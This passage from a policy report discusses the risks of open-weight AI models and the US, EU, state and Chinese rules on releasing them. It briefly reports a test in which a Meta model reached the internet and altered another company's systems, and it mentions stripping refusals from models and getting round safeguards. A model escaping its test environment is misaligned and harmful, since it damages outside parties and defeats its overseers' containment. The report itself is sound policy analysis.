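If each attack has the same 2% chance of becoming public, a lack of reports is only weak evidence that no attacks with local models have happened. After 50 such attacks, there would be a 36% chance that none had become public. That chance would fall below 5% only after about 150 attacks.

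The longer a model is available without reports of serious attacks, the stronger the evidence that it hasn't led to any. Suppose someone starts with a 50% estimate that GLM-5.3 has led to serious attacks. If such attacks would have a 30% chance of becoming public within six weeks, six weeks without reports should lower that estimate to 41%. If they would have a 90% chance of becoming public within a year, a year without reports should lower it to 9%.

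If an attack shut down a country's banks or power stations for a week, everyone would notice, even if nobody ever identified the model used. As Lambert argued, the lack of any such event in the first weeks is fairly good evidence against the most alarming forecasts of immediate disaster. It is poor evidence about fraud, stolen passwords and quiet spying, which victims may never notice or may not report.

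A surge in break-ins would not prove his opponents right either, because during the same months closed models improved, ARTEX became available and researchers published far more flaws. The monthly number of newly catalogued flaws rose from about 4,000 to 15,000 between April and October, according to Le Fil IA, and each published repair can help an attacker who uses no open-weight model. It would help if security companies reported how often they tried and failed to identify the model behind an attack, because readers currently cannot tell those cases from ones in which nobody looked.

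### Predictions about a first major attack

Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and their co-authors make nine falsifiable predictions in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 15 October 2026. They predict how the first major terrorist attack with AI might happen, whether through hacking or with biological or chemical weapons, and focus on the mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to it.

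In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper explained that an attack must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, to count as a major event. The authors took these figures from laws on frontier AI. The Binance theft was more than six times the financial threshold, but it would count only if it were terrorism, and everything published about it points to robbery.

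One prediction is that a very large attack will probably involve either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one. An attack with a well-protected closed model would be evidence against this. But after a disaster, people would be tempted to call any closed model that had helped "poorly safeguarded", so a fair test needs a standard set in advance, such as how often the model had resisted known jailbreaks. Investigators would also have to identify the model, and might be unable to if the attackers had run it locally and destroyed the machine. Because the prediction covers both kinds of model, it could come true without showing whether open weights had made the attack more likely.

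## Government rules: thresholds, exemptions and review before release

Casper and his co-authors define a major event using figures from laws meant to prevent one. Most of these laws contain little about published weights. The US government considered restricting published weights in 2024 but decided to wait for better evidence.

### The decision to monitor

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, wrote the report. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) considered restricting such models, monitoring them, or simply promoting openness.

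NTIA chose monitoring because it found the evidence too weak to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* says the government should collect evidence, evaluate it and act on the results, while keeping the option to restrict some classes of model later. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* lists export controls and bans on wide distribution as possible restrictions.

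Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had set out the marginal risk argument five months earlier in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). If a model repeats what anyone can read on Wikipedia, for example, publishing its weights adds no risk. They assess the added risk in six steps, using the automated search for software flaws as one example.

| Step | Their answer in 2024 | What has changed |
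|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states search software for flaws | Models can now turn many flaws into exploits |
| Existing risk without open models | Older tools already automate much of the search | Closed models have raised this risk too |
| Existing defences | Layers of protection, payments for reporting flaws | Faster updates, searches by AI |
| Evidence of added risk | No known malicious use of open models for this | GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox in a test |
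| Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Still true, but each patch can help attackers |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better tools, and the balance does not shift dramatically | The defenders' lead is sometimes only months |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded from the 2024 answers that open models added little risk in this field. The same method led them to the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Photo editing had made such images possible for decades, but a model retrained on one person's photographs let unskilled people make them, and good defences seemed hard to build.

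They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those studies could not show that open models added risk, though this did not prove that the risk was low.

The paper's answers on hacking are weaker now, because in 2024 nobody could yet point to an open model that had found a way into a current browser for about $1,000. The premise about defenders' tools is still partly true, because selected organisations had Mythos Preview for roughly four months before GLM-5.3 came out. On biology, the paper cited two studies that found language models gave little more access to dangerous information than the internet did. Both studies predate gpt-oss, and a retrained copy of that model beat human experts on written questions about creating biological threats.

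They doubted that providers of closed models could reliably identify attackers, since ordinary security work also involves searching for flaws. That argument has held up well, as Fable 5's classifiers turn away many legitimate testers.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the added risk against the benefits. Its results also apply only to the time of the analysis, so a policy of monitoring makes sense only if somebody repeats the analysis as models improve and is willing to change the policy.

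### The June 2026 order

President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, his administration left the choice between open and closed release to developers and promised to help open models, partly by giving researchers and start-ups better access to computing power. It also told CAISI to evaluate American and foreign models for security risks, so the government kept the monitoring that NTIA had recommended.

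The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) added a voluntary review before release. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, decides when a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". The government keeps the tests used for that decision secret.

A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order states that this part does not authorise any requirement to get a licence or approval to publish a model.

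The order does not mention open weights. The details are in a separate framework, which officials previewed to companies on 4 August and do not plan to publish. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The framework also says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials had told the industry they might extend it to open models later.

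The framework therefore leaves out open-weight models, for which review before release matters most because their developers cannot withdraw them later. Still, the government has a reason to begin with closed models. They were ahead in hacking, so testing them gives the earliest warning of what open models may soon do.

Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well on the test without making it safer, but it also makes planning difficult. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works.

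The order does not exclude foreign developers, but they have little reason to volunteer unless they expect to gain the US government's goodwill, because taking part delays a release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

Other parts of the order could help against attacks with any model, because they don't depend on knowing which model an attacker used or who published it. They set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches, direct agencies to help rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, and tell prosecutors to prioritize cases of hacking with AI.

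### Bills in Congress

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced a bill for a compulsory scheme in the House on 23 July, and it went to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the developer's later training as well as the original run.

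The bill treats publishing weights as deployment, which it defines to include giving others a model to copy or modify. Releasing the weights of a previously closed model can also count as a "substantial modification". The developer would then have to publish a new report on the model's abilities and risks, even if it had already published one for the closed version. Officials would have 180 days to write the criteria for when this applies.

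The duties grow with the size of the company, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains.

| Developer | Size over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any size, with a model above 10^26 operations | Publish reports on models, report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit |
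| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Also pay a licensed outside body to assess its precautions continuously |

The licensed body would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a comparison that Kapoor and colleagues left out. If the body found an imminent danger, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the developer's work on the model or its release, initially for up to 45 days. Breaking such an order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

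The bill also excludes risk from information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as GPT or Kimi). A developer therefore could not claim this exclusion on the grounds that a rival's open-weight model already gives the same answers. That would help prevent small increases in risk from adding up to a large one. However, another clause covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from a freely downloadable model is public.

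The bill is less clear about people who retrain somebody else's model. If the operations used to train the original model counted towards their total, a hobbyist who made a small change to a very large model might be classed as a frontier developer. If those operations did not count, hardly anyone who removes a model's safeguards would have any duties under the bill.

Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. For an open-weight model, the usefulness of that power would depend on whether the government could block the model before its weights were published. Both proposals would override some state laws.

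### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Developers are exempt from both duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, along with information about its design and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

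The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 define open-source narrowly, excluding any licence that requires some users to obtain a separate commercial agreement. GLM-5.2's MIT licence probably qualifies, but Kimi K3's licence, which sets conditions for larger hosting companies, probably does not. This is slightly perverse, because those conditions give Moonshot some influence over its model's hosts, while Z.ai has none under the MIT licence.

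A model loses the exemption if it poses systemic risk, meaning that its abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this when training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the developer must test the model against attack, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk on other grounds, including its abilities.

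A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. For open-weight models, it emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, as Özcan and colleagues describe. The warnings help honest businesses that adapt a model, but criminals can ignore them.

Under the guidelines, someone who retrains a published model takes on a developer's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so the people who do it generally have no duties under these rules.

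Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. GLM-5.3 came out about three weeks after enforcement began and does not qualify for this extension.

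### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Like the FRONTIER Act, it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts later training by the developer toward that threshold. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the law protects employees who report dangers. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at about the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require yearly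 independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

These laws mainly require disclosure, and California's does not prohibit developers from publishing weights. A published framework at least lets outsiders compare a developer's actions with it. Meta released Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own framework, and a state with such a law could ask Meta to explain the omission.

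Incident reports are less useful for open-weight models because developers don't learn about most of what happens on private machines, so they can't report it. Yearly audits are also less useful because people may have downloaded a model months before the auditor arrives.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting by frontier developers. Companies would have one set of rules instead of several, but states could not act if the federal rules proved too weak.

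### What a compute threshold misses

Lawmakers chose operations as a trigger partly because a developer can estimate them before it trains a model. A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 6 allows for calculating a prediction and then working out how to adjust each weight.

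DeepSeek's V3, the base for R1, uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its main training run therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the US one. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion weights per token. If Moonshot trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the number Alibaba used for its Qwen3 models, the run would have taken about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold but well below the US one. K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach the US threshold.

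The threshold also misses many of the best closed models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of the computing power they used had usually been too high. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would not have to publish reports on those models, and the Commerce Secretary could not use the bill's emergency power to suspend them.

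A related problem arises with GLM-5.3, whose gains over GLM-5.2 came entirely from further training. Both the bill and California's law count that training, but this helps only if it pushes the total over a threshold. Suppose GLM-5.2 used 2 × 10^25 operations and the further training added 1 × 10^25, for a total of 3 × 10^25. A threshold at either 10^25 or 10^26 would treat the two models identically.

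More efficient training will make a fixed threshold less useful. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to consider efficiency when they review the threshold, but allows them only to raise it. This protects small companies from growing paperwork as computing gets cheaper, but leaves officials no way to include a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous.

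A compute threshold is still an easy way to spare most developers from dangerous-capability tests they do not need, but it works poorly as the only test. The EU's power to designate smaller models is a sensible addition, and the June order avoids the problem by relying on direct tests of hacking ability. Unfortunately, its framework does not apply to GLM-5.3 or any other open-weight model.

### Rules and guidance in China

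China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that the rules focused on content, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected abilities. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they apply more clearly to Z.ai's own chatbot than to a copy of GLM-5.3 downloaded in London.

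According to Tse and colleagues, guidance on open models from the national standards body TC260 recommends that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security. The guidance may shape what large companies do, but it is not a ban.

The framework by Tse and colleagues is the most detailed Chinese proposal for open weights. Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote it together and published it in November 2026. It is voluntary for developers. It separates "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, from "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for stronger precautions.

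Its most useful recommendation is that developers set stricter triggers for open models than for closed ones. If monitoring prevented four-fifths of the harm a closed model would otherwise cause, an open model with the same abilities would cause five times as much harm, so developers should set its trigger at a lower level of ability. Under the framework, developers choose that level by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can cope.

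Tse and colleagues leave out the risk of losing control over AI because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They also point out a problem with rules that require labels on AI-generated content. A company can add a hidden mark to everything its hosted model produces, but someone who runs the model privately can remove the marking.

Z.ai helped write this advice three months after it released GLM-5.3. Its next major release will show whether it follows the advice.

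### After publication and across borders

How effective each measure can be depends on whether the weights are already public and whether the developer has offices, customers or money in the government's territory.

| Measure | After the weights are public | Against a developer abroad |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Its framework disclaims any restriction on open models | Depends on the developer volunteering |
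| FRONTIER Act, if passed | The government could fine the developer or stop it offering the model, but could not recall copies | Covers developers active in US commerce, but fines are hard to collect without US assets |
| State laws | States can penalise missing reports | The same difficulty |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can order withdrawal from the market, but cannot recall copies | Developers of systemic-risk models need a representative in the EU |
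| China's Interim Measures | Regulators can act against public services in China that use the model | Regulators can block foreign services, but private copies are harder to find |
| US sanctions or export controls | Can stop US companies dealing with the developer | Most effective if the developer needs US customers or suppliers |

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Model libraries and large cloud companies are obvious candidates. NTIA similarly noted in 2024 that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which makes legal takedown requests more effective.

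The US government has considered several measures against Chinese models. Axios reports that one was an order that would let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another was to put the developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table", according to Lawfare.

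Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over claims that it had copied American models. Zhou describes a narrower response that includes bans on government purchases and support for American open models. A purchasing ban protects government systems from faults in Chinese models but does not stop criminals from using those models.

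### The case for reviewing open models

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes banning open models as a class but wants the government to review them like closed ones. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) uses Meta as an example. During a security test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt the newer model from the same tests.

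Opponents reply that reviewing safeguards is pointless if users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also get round a closed model's safeguards, by retraining the model or by training another model on its answers. This is only partly convincing, because the developer of a closed model can detect some of these attempts and close the accounts. A better answer is to review the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

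A review also needs consequences for models that fail. MacCarthy would ban them and enforce the ban through model libraries and cloud companies. He compares this with gun control, where governments accept that some criminals will evade the law. Weights are easier to copy than guns, but a ban could still deter casual offenders.

### The case against

The industry letter of July 2026 warned against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). None of the first 25 companies to sign sold access to a closed frontier model (James, 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). They included chipmakers, server companies and cloud operators, which can profit when customers run their own models. OpenAI, which sells closed models, signed later (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs letter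 from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*).

Review could entrench the largest closed companies, because much of its cost is the same for small and large companies. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on review, while one with $50 million would spend 10%. The FRONTIER Act's tiers reduce this problem by reserving the most expensive duties for the biggest spenders. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

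Another concern is that US rules would stop only US releases. Just Security argues that shutting down US open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would lead universities, start-ups and foreign governments to build on Chinese models instead. This is a strong argument against a general ban but a much weaker one against a 30-day review, since Z.ai voluntarily delayed GLM-5.3 by about two weeks without obviously losing users. A review with no deadline, or one that developers expected to end in refusal, would be closer to a ban.

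Exempting open models can also favour Chinese developers, because they publish many of the best ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the framework could give them a "boost". Reviewing only closed models slows American companies but not their Chinese open-weight rivals, although the difference is small while the scheme remains voluntary.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on open models, arguing that they fail to achieve their aims and have serious unintended consequences. It recommends that policymakers look instead to the companies that provide access to models, which are often best placed to act. MacCarthy also wants to work through these companies, but the two sides disagree about whether a government should have the power to make them remove a model.

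Neither approach works if the host is in an uncooperative country. MacCarthy therefore wants an agreement with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would require models to pass a safety review for access to the US market. The review requirement would put some pressure on Z.ai and Moonshot, which sell hosted access as well as giving away weights, but it would have to influence them before they released the weights.
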